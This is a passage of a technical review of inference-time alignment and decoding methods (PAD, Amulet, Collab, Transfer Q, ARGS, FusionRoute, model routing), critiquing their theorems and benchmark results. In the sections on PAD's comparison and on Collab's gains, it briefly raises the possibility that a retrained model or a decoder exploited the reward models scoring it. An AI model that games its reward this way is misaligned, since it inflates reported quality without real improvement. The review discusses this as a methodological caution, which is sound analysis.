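The preference model is a network trained on judgements that someone had to collect. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) examines when such learning is possible.

They assume for simplicity that every answer is either good or bad. The learner does not know the true reward, but knows a class of possible rewards that includes it. On almost every prompt, the fixed model writes a good answer with probability at least γ. The learner receives m training prompts, each with k labelled answers from the fixed model. It then sees a new prompt with k unlabelled answers and has to pick a good one. A class is learnable if finite values of k and m are enough to reach any chosen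 level of reliability, whichever reward in the class is true.

Some classes are learnable with no training data. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, a plain one that is always acceptable and a joke that is acceptable only on some prompts, with no pattern. The system should draw enough answers and return the plain one if it appears. If only the joke appears, it is almost certainly acceptable, because the fixed model is assumed to write a good answer reasonably often.

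Choosing a good answer can be much easier than learning which answers are good. In this example, the full reward is impossible to learn because labels on old prompts give no information about jokes on new ones. A standard method that fits a reward to the labels and then picks the highest-scoring answer can fail here, since it may score jokes as fine on all new prompts and choose them where they are not.

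Other classes are impossible to learn. Suppose instead that exactly one of the two answers to each prompt is good, and that every combination is possible across an unlimited number of prompts. Labels on a thousand prompts then give no information about the next one. When both answers appear in the sample, the learner can only guess and will be wrong half the time.

Hanneke and colleagues turn this contrast into a general rule. Suppose each prompt in a list has two answers, one marked good and the other bad. A class of rewards "shatters" the list if it contains a matching reward for every possible way of marking the answers. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that the class shatters, and the class is learnable if and only if this number is finite. It is zero in the example with jokes, because no plain answer is bad under any reward in that class, and infinite in the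 second example. Since the class of all possible rewards includes the second example, no system can learn preferences without assuming something about them.

For a learnable class, the proof gives a method in which the learner uses the labels to train a comparator that picks the better of two answers, then runs a tournament that compares every pair of candidates. If the comparator is right whenever it compares a good answer with a bad one, each good answer beats all the bad ones. A bad answer can then beat only other bad answers, so the overall winner must be good.

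Coverage affects how much training data the method needs, as well as how many answers it must draw per prompt. For a failure rate of 5%, it needs 8 answers per prompt if half of the model's answers are good, and 369 if one in a hundred is. The number of labelled prompts in the proof grows roughly with the square of the number of answers per prompt, so the second case needs about 2,000 times as many labelled prompts. Fewer may be enough, since the smallest sufficient number is still an open question.

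The theory does not establish whether human preferences form a learnable class. It also uses good-or-bad labels, while developers usually collect comparisons between answers that differ in degree. Hanneke and colleagues leave that case open, and they do not examine whether the same labels would be more useful for fine-tuning the model.

### Steering by a preference the user states

In the example with three groups, the balanced mixture gives each person their favourite answer only a third of the time. With information about each user's group, a system could give the favourite every time. Personalised decoding aims for something similar, starting from a preference the user states in words.

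*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2025) strengthens the effect of an instruction in the prompt. At each token, the decoder runs the model once with an instruction, such as a request for a concise answer, and once without it. The difference between the two sets of log-probabilities shows which tokens the instruction favours. The decoder adds a multiple of this difference to the log-probabilities from the run with the instruction, recalculates the difference and repeats this many times. A KL penalty limits how far the result moves from that run's original distribution. Emulated fine-tuning uses a similar subtraction, but with an aligned and an unaligned model.

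Suppose the model chooses between a short opening and a long one, and the instruction raises the probability of the short one from 0.3 to 0.4. With the paper's settings, the first update raises that probability to about 0.50, and it reaches about 0.84 by the 60th round. The paper's proof that this process converges requires a step size below one third at the chosen penalty strength, but the experiments used 10. With those settings, the instruction's effect keeps growing slowly, which may help explain why too many rounds lowered the scores.

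Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet with four models on four datasets, requesting creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Amulet had the highest reward-model score in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference. The gains varied greatly between models. For creative answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 0.34 with the instruction alone to 0.56 with Amulet. For verbose answers, Qwen2-7B's fell from 0.32 to 0.30. Strong steering can also damage the text. One verbose reply about travel scams included the non-word "unwavelmable". Amulet took 113 milliseconds per token, compared with 21 for ordinary prompting, although ordinary prompting ran on better-optimised software.

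*SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) amplifies an instruction in much the same way, but first uses GPT-4.1 to score a draft and steers more strongly when the score is low. It beat Aligner-7B, a model trained to rewrite other models' answers, on helpfulness and honesty, and roughly matched it on harmlessness.

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model fixed but trains a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model converts the stated preference into weights on learned features of the text. At each step, it scores the language model's ten most likely tokens. The decoder adds this score to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. A new preference changes only the feature weights. A theorem in the paper bounds the loss on a new preference according to how far its feature weights are from those of the nearest preference already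 solved, so the guarantee is weaker for unusual preferences.

The table compares PAD with several methods that involve fine-tuning, when each method had to be helpful, harmless and humorous at once. The reward is an average over the three qualities, and GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat those of the base model. Personalized soups merges the weights of separately trained models.

| Method | Reward, P-Soups prompts | GPT-4 wins, P-Soups | Reward, HelpSteer prompts | GPT-4 wins, HelpSteer |
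|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the prompt | 0.18 | 76% | 0.06 | 60% |
| MORLHF | 0.68 | 33% | 0.43 | 58% |
| Personalized soups | −0.09 | 81% | 0.09 | 68% |
| MOD | 0.74 | 74% | 0.56 | 59% |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78% | 0.70 | 69% |

PAD has the highest reward on both sets of prompts, but its advantage is much smaller when GPT-4 is the judge. On the P-Soups prompts, stating the preference in the prompt did almost as well as PAD. MORLHF, the retrained model, more than doubled the base model's reward of 0.32 but won only 33% of comparisons. Either its training went badly or MORLHF exploited the reward models, so beating MORLHF is weak evidence against fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward scores sometimes disagree with GPT-4. PAD also roughly doubled generation time and memory use.

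Chen and colleagues tested PAD on eight combinations of preferences outside the training set, such as "expert, informative and creative" or "concise and factual". GPT-4 judged PAD better than both prompting and MetaAligner, another trained rewriting model, on all eight. Some of these preferences were not entirely new, since the training data already covered correctness, complexity and verbosity.

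None of these experiments on personalised decoding included a model fine-tuned for an individual user. MORLHF and the merged models were built for fixed objectives, and the "users" were short descriptions written by the researchers. A proper test would train a small adapter on each person's past choices, give the decoder the same information, and let that person judge both on new prompts. It would also need to account for people who never state their preferences, which Chen and colleagues note is common in real conversations.

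## Collab: switching between aligned models at every token

PAD steers one fixed model with a reward model built to handle many preferences. Collab (Chakraborty et al., ICLR 2025) instead generates each answer by switching between several fixed models that other developers have already aligned. The user supplies a target reward, which may differ from every reward used to align those models. At every token, the decoder picks the model whose continuation has the highest estimated target reward.

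### Three ways to guide a single model

Collab builds on methods that steer one model towards a reward. These earlier methods differ mainly in how they predict the final reward of an unfinished answer.

Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the prefix scorer that makes this forecast in controlled decoding. The simpler one uses answers written by the reference model and trains the scorer to predict the reward of a whole answer from its opening. The other uses the fact that an opening's value must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. This lets the scorer learn from answers that the reference model didn't write. Each new reward needs its own scorer, though a scorer trained for one model also helped when attached to another.

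Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, did without the scorer. Their decoder takes the model's most likely next tokens, usually ten, and gives each one the score

model's score for the token + w × reward of the text so far, including the token.

ARGS then keeps the best token. The weight w sets how strongly the reward counts. Any ordinary reward model will work, but these models are trained on complete answers, and ARGS uses them to score partial ones. A refusal that starts abruptly but continues with a kind explanation may score badly after three words. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most likely token. Beyond a certain w, the reward fell again, and Khanov and colleagues suspect that the decoder was then favouring short-term reward.

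A better forecast requires a model that would finish the answer well. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, pointed out that many such models can already be downloaded. Their decoder takes ten candidate tokens, has an aligned model write the rest of the answer after each, and scores the complete texts with the target reward. They call this direct transfer when the aligned model was tuned for the target reward.

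Indirect transfer is for a model aligned to a reward other than the target. The formula behind RLHF shows how to correct for the difference by multiplying the probability of each completion by exp((target reward − model's own reward)/β) and rescaling. Suppose the aligned model has two possible completions, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Its own reward rates them 1 and 0, while the target reward rates them 0 and 2. The uncorrected forecast of the target reward is 0.4. With β = 1, the corrected probabilities are about 0.17 and 0.83, and the forecast rises to 1.67. But the good completion appears in only one sample out of five, and if the aligned model almost never wrote it, there would rarely be a sample of it to reweight.

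The theorem for Transfer Q applies only to direct transfer, and its bound depends on coverage. It limits the loss, compared with the best possible policy, to β times the KL divergence of that policy from the reference model, minus a nonnegative term. If the best policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. With β = 0.1, the first term is 1.38. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only if the subtracted term is more than 0.38.

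### The argument against relying on one model

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that decoding from a single aligned model must fail on some tasks because different tasks make conflicting demands. For example, one user wants brief answers and another wants thorough ones, so a certain long answer is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. A single model is tuned for one reward, and the value that reward gives the answer must differ from at least one user's rating by at least 0.5. A pool with one model for each user matches both ratings exactly.

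The argument is sound when two people send the same prompt and want different things, but much weaker when the prompt itself distinguishes the tasks. A reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so a single model can learn to be faithful when asked for a summary and inventive when asked for a poem, without conflict. Even conflicting preferences can fit in one model if the user states them, as Lee, Cho and Park showed with a model that takes the weighting of objectives as part of its prompt. Variety alone therefore doesn't make a pool of models necessary. A pool's advantage has to come from skills or preferences that the fixed models have and that nobody wants to train into one model.

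### How Collab picks a token

At each position in the answer, the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Every model in the pool reads the prompt and the text so far, and proposes its ten most likely next tokens.
2. For each proposal, the decoder forecasts the target reward of the finished answer, on the assumption that the model which proposed the token also writes all the rest.
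3. The decoder subtracts a KL penalty for drift from a reference model.
4. It adds the token with the highest result to the answer, and all the models start again from the new text.

In symbols, the score of token z from model j is

Q_j(z) − α × KL,

where Q_j is the value function of model j for the target reward and α is the strength of the penalty. Unlike indirect transfer, the method doesn't reweight a model's completions to suit the target. It takes each model as it is and relies on the choice between them.

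Suppose a parent asks for an explanation of vaccines that a six-year-old would enjoy, and the pool holds a medical model and a storytelling model. The target reward values both accuracy and charm. With invented numbers, two of the proposals from each model might score like this:

| Proposed by | Token | Expected target reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | Vaccines | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
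| Medical model | Imagine | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Storytelling model | Vaccines | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Storytelling model | Imagine | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Collab outputs "Imagine". Both models proposed that word, but it scores higher from the storytelling model, which would continue the story better. A few words later, when the text explains how the body learns to recognise a germ, the medical model may have the higher predicted score and supply the next token.

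Collab chooses between models using only the target reward, so it needs no trained router or task labels for prompts. This makes it easy to add another model, but the results then depend entirely on the quality of the reward and the forecasts.

### The theorem and its missing factor of two

The main theorem in the paper limits how much target reward Collab can lose compared with the best policy for that reward. Leaving the penalties in words, it reads

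loss ≤ δ + KL terms.

Here δ is the distance from the target reward to the nearest model's own reward, where distance means the largest difference between the two rewards on any single answer. The KL terms arise because the models and the decoder optimize reward minus a penalty, rather than reward alone.

Collab should do well on a new task if at least one model in the pool was aligned to something very similar. Adding a model can lower δ but never raise it.

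The printed bound contains δ once, but the proof in the appendix needs it twice. The proof compares the best policy for the target with the nearest model in two steps:

- The best policy's target reward can exceed the nearest model's score on its own reward by at most δ. Switching from one reward to the other changes any policy's score by at most δ, and no policy beats the model on the model's own reward.
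- The model's score on its own reward can exceed its score on the target reward by at most another δ.

Adding the steps gives 2δ, again plus the KL terms. A small example shows why the extra δ is needed. Suppose the model's own reward is 0.51 for answer A and 0.50 for answer B, while the target reward is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. The two rewards differ by 0.50 on each answer, so δ is 0.50. With a negligible penalty, the model writes A and loses 0.99 of target reward, which is almost 2δ. If A and B differed only in their last token and the model proposed both tokens, Collab would correct this mistake because it scores them with the target reward. When the answers diverge only after the token being chosen, its forecast is based on the model writing A.

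The correction doesn't change the general message, since both versions of the bound shrink to the KL terms when some model was tuned for exactly the target. It does change the guarantee for an unfamiliar task. The user who cares about legal accuracy might face two answers that the models rate equally, though only one is legally accurate. The target rates the accurate answer 1 and the other 0. Any model that gives both the same rating must be at least 0.5 away from the target on one of them, so δ is at least 0.5. Read literally, the printed bound could still guarantee half of the available reward, while the corrected bound allows a loss of all of it.

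### Generalised policy improvement

The idea of choosing each action by its value under several old policies comes from reinforcement learning. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) called it generalised policy improvement in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has several policies, each good at some earlier task, and faces a new reward in the same environment. At every step, it works out what each action would be worth if it then followed each old policy, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

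They proved that if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good on the new task as every old policy. This is because the agent can always keep following the policy that had the highest value, and it switches only when another policy's value is at least as high. The new policy can be strictly better than all the old ones when different old policies are best in different situations.

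Collab applies nearly the same rule to text, but adds a KL penalty and considers only a short list of tokens from each model. The older guarantee is in some ways more useful for Collab than the bound with δ. It implies that Collab would do at least as well as the best single model in the pool, however unusual the target, if there were no penalty, the forecasts were exact, and each model always wrote its own most likely token. But this guarantee is only relative to the pool, so if all the models are poor, Collab's answers can be poor too.

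The values are never exact in practice. If each one is wrong by up to ε, Barreto and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the factor by which the agent discounts each future step. A language model gets its reward at the end and usually has no discount, so the same reasoning allows a loss of 2ε at every token. Over 128 tokens, an error of 0.01 could add up to a loss of 2.56 in the worst case, more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. Real errors will partly cancel, but a forecast based on one sampled completion can easily be off by far more than 0.01.

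Their second theorem resembles Collab's. It assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and bounds the loss on a new task in terms of the distance between that task's weights and those of the nearest solved task. PAD's guarantee for new preferences has the same form. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. The bounds in both papers include the factor of two, and the 2016 proof splits the loss into the same two steps as the proof in Collab's appendix.

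In one of the 2016 experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, while the rewards for three classes of object changed over 250 tasks. It earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies. The agent had an advantage that Collab lacks, because it stored how much of each feature every old policy would collect, so a new reward only required new weights and a quick multiplication. Nobody has a comparable list of features for the quality of an essay, and Collab has to forecast the reward of each possible continuation.

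### Why a large distance makes the bound say little

The distance δ is the largest difference between two rewards on any answer, including answers that no model would write. Two rewards may match on thousands of ordinary answers and still differ by the full range on an unusual one. Once δ reaches half the range of the target reward, the corrected bound permits any outcome.

Collab can succeed even when δ is large. In the legal example, the target reward gives the accurate answer a higher score, so Collab will choose it if one of the models proposes the necessary tokens and would then finish correctly. δ does not measure whether this happens. That depends on coverage, especially on whether the right token is among the ten proposals at the places where it matters.

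The distance can also be large for a model that suits the task perfectly. A model trained on exactly twice the target reward, with a negligible penalty, would rank all answers correctly, but the two rewards would differ by 1 for an answer whose target reward is 1. Adding a constant to every reward has a similar effect. Anyone who wants to use the bound has to put the rewards on a common scale first. For many downloaded models, δ is hard even to estimate because the developers' full training reward isn't public.

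One response is to add models to the pool until every likely target is close to one of them. Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of tasks this way, with a library of skills. But the library grows quickly with the number of qualities. Covering every weighting in steps of 0.2 takes 21 models for three qualities and 252 for six. Developers would then be training a model for each preference again, which Collab was meant to avoid.

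### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested seven setups, each with a pair of chat models of roughly 7 billion weights, on prompts from two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF and Berkeley Nectar. They mainly compared Collab with Transfer Q using one of the two models alone. This is a sensible control because Transfer Q uses the same kind of forecast without the switching.

Collab's average reward was "up to 1.56x" the baseline's, a figure that reflects the most favourable setup. The researchers normalised the rewards so that Collab's average is 1, which puts the baseline in that comparison at about 0.64. Like MOD's percentage gain, this ratio depends on an arbitrary zero point. Averages of 3 and 2 give a ratio of 1.5, but adding 10 to every score changes the averages to 13 and 12 and the ratio to 1.08, even though the answers are the same.

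GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 prompts. Like the earlier papers, this one reports how often the new method won or tied. The table puts Collab's range beside the results of its forerunners, with one figure for each setup:

| Method | Rival | Wins or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Most likely token every time | 64.33 |
| ARGS | Ordinary sampling, two versions | 54.33, 55.33 |
| ARGS | PPO | 72.33 |
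| Transfer Q | DPO | 70.67, 77.34, 70.00 |
| Transfer Q | Controlled decoding, approximated | 66.67, 65.34, 67.34 |
| Collab | Other decoding methods | 50.00 to 73.75 |

Ties count as successes on this measure, so two equally good methods that tie on a fifth of the prompts would both score 60%. In its weakest comparison, Collab won or tied on 50.00% of prompts and lost on the other half, so at best it matched the other method. In its strongest, it lost on 26.25%, which is a clear lead unless ties were very common. The abstract's figure of 71.89% is also a win-or-tie rate, although it is worded as if it were an improvement of that size.

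The rates for Transfer Q and ARGS correspond to whole numbers of the 300 prompts, apart from rounding, but most of Collab's do not. For example, 73.75% of 300 is 221.25. GPT-4's verdicts may have been unusable for some prompts, or the researchers may have averaged over several runs. Either would be harmless, but it leaves the sample size uncertain. Even with all 300 prompts, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

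The length of the answers is also uncertain. Transfer Q and Collab both report limits of 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the answer, and Transfer Q cites ARGS for these settings. But ARGS (Khanov et al.) reports the reverse, 2,048 for the prompt and 128 for the answer. If the Transfer Q and Collab experiments actually used the ARGS settings, all the evidence comes from answers about a paragraph long.

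From an ablation on the diversity of the model pool, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that Collab gains more when its models differ more. This is plausible, since a copy of the first model would propose the same tokens and predict the same rewards. But replacing the second model with a more different one also changes its quality, and the two effects are hard to separate with only a few pairs. Not all of their own setups combine very different models, as one pairs two versions of Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral-7B.

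### Whether the gains amount to alignment with a new task

The average reward in the results is measured with the same reward that chooses the tokens, so reward hacking could again go unnoticed. Collab gives it more opportunities because two models proposing ten tokens each offer 20 candidates at every step, while Transfer Q with one model considers ten. Some of the extra reward may come from this wider search, and a single model proposing 20 tokens would gain that part too. GPT-4 had no part in the decoding, so its judgements provide a partial check. They mostly favour Collab by less than the ratio of 1.56 might suggest.

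The tasks also varied little. Chakraborty and colleagues had used the same two datasets for Transfer Q, and summarised the preferences in them as "helpful and harmless" for HH-RLHF and "accurate, helpful, and harmless" for Nectar. Developers tune general chat models for much the same qualities, so some model in the pool should already be fairly close to the target. The experiments therefore support the claim in the conditions where it is most likely to hold. They included no tasks with a proof to check or a program to run, and no preference that ordinary chat training would leave out.

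None of the comparisons includes a model fine-tuned on the target reward, which is the most important omission for choosing between decoding and training. The earlier studies did a little better. Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS, PPO and DPO from the same starting model, OPT-1.3b, which is small and older. The average rewards were 5.98, 5.88 and 5.65 respectively, and ARGS repeated itself less, but the scores came from the same reward model that guided ARGS. GPT-4 preferred Transfer Q's responses to those of DPO models, but in those tests Transfer Q used the DPO model to write its continuations, so it improved on fine-tuning rather than replacing it. For indirect transfer, the researchers artificially altered some reward models to create new targets, and noted that no DPO model existed for those targets.

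Collab's experiments show that switching between two chat models often produces better-rated conversation than decoding from one of them. To test whether switching can replace training, researchers would have to fine-tune one of the same models on the target reward and compare the two approaches across different kinds of tasks, as Xiong and colleagues later did with mathematics, code and instruction following.

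## Fixed experts against a fine-tuned model in mathematics, code and instruction following

Xiong and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested Collab on tasks much more varied than conversation. They compared it with their own method, FusionRoute, with other ways of combining the same fixed models, and with a fine-tuned model.

### Three experts and five benchmarks

The experiment used two families of models, Llama-3 with 8 billion weights and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. Each family had an expert in mathematics, one in code and one in following instructions. Most of the experts came from *MergeBench*, a collection that He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built for research on merging weights. They trained the mathematics experts on 591,000 problems, the code experts on 110,000 programming exercises and Gemma's instruction expert on 29,900 examples. The Llama mathematics expert also received reinforcement learning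 on 72,400 competition problems. Llama's instruction expert was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for the other two Llama experts.

For mathematics, Xiong and colleagues used 400 problems from GSM8K and all 500 from MATH500, a selection of the MATH competition problems. For code, they used 500 short programming tasks from MBPP and all 164 from HumanEval. The other 400 prompts came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a résumé with at least 12 placeholders in square brackets. They limited answers to 400 tokens, and the decoder always picked the most likely token.

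In whole-answer selection, each of the three experts wrote a full answer and a reward model picked one. Collab used the same kind of reward model at every token. Both methods used general-purpose reward models, which do not run code or check arithmetic.

### A router that also writes

FusionRoute's router is a complete language model that starts as a copy of the instruction expert with one small layer added. At every token, it uses the text so far to score each expert and compute its own next-token logits. The decoder takes the expert with the highest score, adds the router's log-probabilities to that expert's, and picks the token with the highest sum.

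The addition lets the router override an expert's choice of token. Suppose the expert gives the wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while the router gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.18 and 0.28, so the right token scores higher. If the expert gave the wrong token 0.9, the wrong token would score higher.

Training has two stages. In the first, the router trains on 200,000 supervised examples from PerfectBlend, a mixture of mathematics, code and instruction data. It learns to predict the next token, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and to score the experts. It learns the scores only from positions where the experts' top predictions differ, because a token that all three predict, such as a comma, doesn't show which expert to trust. At those positions, training adjusts the scores so that a weighted combination of the experts gives the correct token more probability.

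The second stage mixes another 100,000 supervised examples with 100,000 preference pairs. Xiong and colleagues train on the pairs with a version of DPO that counts both the expert's and the router's preferences between the two answers. When the router is neutral, the training step has a strength of about 0.05 if the expert already favours the better answer by 3 on DPO's scale, and 0.73 if the expert favours the worse answer by 1. The router therefore learns mostly from pairs that the experts rank wrongly. Xiong and colleagues don't train the small scoring layer on the preference pairs, because doing so often made the choice of expert worse.

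FusionRoute cannot show that training is unnecessary. The router it calls "lightweight" is as large as an expert, and the fine-tuned model used for comparison had the same training as the router, but without the scoring layer. The comparison therefore measures what three fixed experts add to a fine-tuned model.

### What the scores say about fixed models

The table gives the share of problems solved in the Llama-3 family. "Switching only" is FusionRoute without the router's added logits.

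| Llama-3, 8B | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics expert | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.426 |
| Code expert | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.430 |
| Instruction expert | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.512 |
| Whole-answer selection | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.466 |
| Collab | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.502 |
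| Switching only | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.522 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.536 |
| FusionRoute | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.566 |

The averages are as published. The five scores for whole-answer selection average 0.446, so the published 0.466 is probably a misprint. The fine-tuned model's scores average 0.534, and rounding could explain the difference from its published average.

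In the Gemma-2 family, every average is lower:

| Gemma-2, 2B | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics expert | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.398 |
| Code expert | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.350 |
| Instruction expert | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.290 |
| Whole-answer selection | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.408 |
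| Collab | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.360 |
| Switching only | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.384 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.394 |
| FusionRoute | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.426 |

Collab scored about three points below the fine-tuned model in both model families. It also scored below the best single expert, which was the instruction expert for Llama and the mathematics expert for Gemma. With exact forecasts and a suitable reward, Collab should at least match its best expert, so either the forecasts must have been inexact or the reward unsuitable.

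The reward model seems to be a large part of the problem, because whole-answer selection needs no forecasts and still did poorly with Llama. On MBPP, the Llama version solved 21% of the tasks, fewer than any of the three experts it chose between. Its average over the five benchmarks was 0.446, slightly below the 0.456 expected from picking an expert at random. Selection worked much better with Gemma, scoring 0.408 against the fine-tuned model's 0.394. No other method in the experiment beat fine-tuning without training a router, though the lead is small enough that it could be due to chance.

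FusionRoute's average score was about three points higher than the fine-tuned model's in each model family. With these sample sizes, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.6 points between two such averages if the errors were independent, so the lead is probably real but not certain. HumanEval is the noisiest benchmark, and its five-point gap for Llama is about eight of 164 problems. Most of the lead comes from mathematics, but the fine-tuned model followed instructions better, by three points for Llama and seven for Gemma.

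Without the added logits, FusionRoute's score dropped by more than four points in each family, to 0.522 and 0.384, both below the fine-tuned model. Switching between fixed experts was therefore not enough to match fine-tuning, even with a trained router, which is consistent with a theorem in the same paper about the limits of pure switching.

Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare answers to 500 prompts held out from PerfectBlend. In both model families, GPT-4o preferred FusionRoute's answers to the fine-tuned model's. FusionRoute and the fine-tuned model had both trained on other PerfectBlend prompts, so the test requests were similar to those in their training data.

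The published examples show the router sending most code to the code expert and most calculation to the mathematics and code experts, while phrases such as "According to" tend to come from the instruction expert. But sensible routing doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the coding example, the program is supposed to find the path through a grid with the lowest total. It fills the first row and column with each cell's own value instead of the running total, so it gives wrong answers on many grids.

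### How strong the fine-tuned model was

FusionRoute had the use of far more training data than its rival. The Llama mathematics expert alone had learned from 591,000 supervised examples, about twice as many as the fine-tuned model saw in all subjects together. The experiment did not include a model trained on everything that the experts and the router had learned from. He and colleagues report that training several specialists costs about as much as training one model on all the tasks. They found that the single model was generally stronger on those tasks than a merged one, particularly when the tasks did not conflict. That comparison concerned merging and not routing, but it suggests that the missing baseline would be a serious competitor. (The two merging methods that Xiong and colleagues tried scored below Collab in both families, with default settings where He and colleagues had tuned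 theirs.)

The starting point may also have been poor in the Gemma family. The instruction expert, from which the router began, solved only 19% of the GSM8K problems. He and colleagues made that expert from the ordinary Gemma-2-2b-it, for which Fei and colleagues measured 63.8%. If the fine-tuned model also began from the instruction expert, as the description suggests, much of its training went into recovering arithmetic that the specialised training had damaged. It ended at 54%, still below the ordinary Gemma-2-2b-it.

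Llama shows a similar pattern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, reports that the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.5% on GSM8K, 51.9% on MATH, 72.6% on HumanEval and 80.4% on IFEval, all higher than FusionRoute's scores in the experiment. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because Meta used different prompts and, for MATH, a different set of problems. The 400-token limit probably also cut off some long solutions. But the experiment's scores, including the fine-tuned model's, were well below the level that ordinary post-training had already reached with the same weights.

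### Choosing the expert by subject

The published scores allow a comparison that Xiong and colleagues do not make. Taking the best expert on each benchmark gives

(0.36 + 0.86 + 0.66 + 0.36 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.582

for Llama, and 0.446 for Gemma. Both are higher than the fine-tuned model's averages and FusionRoute's. For mathematics and code, the fixed experts already had the skills, and the methods for combining them failed to use those skills fully. Instruction following is the exception, since the fine-tuned model beat every expert there.

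This calculation picks the winners after seeing the scores, which favours it slightly because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this the "optimizer's curse". Sending mathematics to the mathematics expert, code to the code expert and everything else to the instruction expert, a rule that could have been chosen before seeing the scores, gives 0.578 and 0.446.

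Such a rule needs a classifier to recognise the subject of each prompt, but the classifier can make mistakes. If it sent misjudged prompts to either of the other experts at random, it could misjudge more than a fifth of the Llama prompts, or about a third of the Gemma prompts, and still match the fine-tuned model. It should make far fewer mistakes than that, because a request for Python code should be easy to tell from a maths word problem.

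Research on routers that choose one model for the whole answer supports the idea that recognising the type of task brings most of the available gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested such routers with 20 models of about 7 billion weights on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the resulting average accuracies:

| Way of choosing the model | Average accuracy (%) |
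|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best router tested | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A correct model for each question if one exists, in hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router came within about a point of choosing a model by dataset, and one of the leading routers does little more than group similar questions. Choosing the best model for each question would add almost 20 points. When at most three of the 20 models had the right answer, two leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar gap on five other benchmarks, with the best router 11 to 30 points below the ideal choice. The gap was only 3 to 6 points on questions that at least half of the models could answer.

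Newer models show a similar division. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 294 questions covering seven types of task in English, Korean and Hindi. The best single model failed on 29 questions that some other model answered correctly in both runs. Assigning one model to each type of task recovered 21 of these. A fixed table of assignments by task and language answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69.

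Lee chose and evaluated the assignments on the same questions. Repeating the whole test with identical settings changed 5.37% of the individual verdicts, so differences of a few questions mean little. All the questions of each type came from one source, so the table may partly reflect the peculiarities of those benchmarks.

A lookup table works only if some model in the pool suits the task. Xiong and colleagues built their experts for mathematics, code and instruction following and tested them on GSM8K, MATH, IFEval and extended versions of MBPP and HumanEval, so the tasks matched the experts almost perfectly. No expert covered contract law, for example, and no benchmark in the main comparison tested a subject without an expert. Every prompt also belonged mainly to one subject, which left little reason to change experts in the middle of an answer. Switching at every token makes more sense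 when a single answer needs two kinds of skill.

### Joining a scientist and a reasoner

Difficult science questions are a natural test for this. A model specialised in chemistry may know what a molecular formula means but reason badly about it, while a general reasoning model may do the opposite. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, combine two such models without training a router. Their decoder works as follows:

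1. The specialist drafts ten tokens.
2. The general model reads the draft and calculates its own probabilities at each of the ten positions.
3. The decoder measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are at each position, from left to right.
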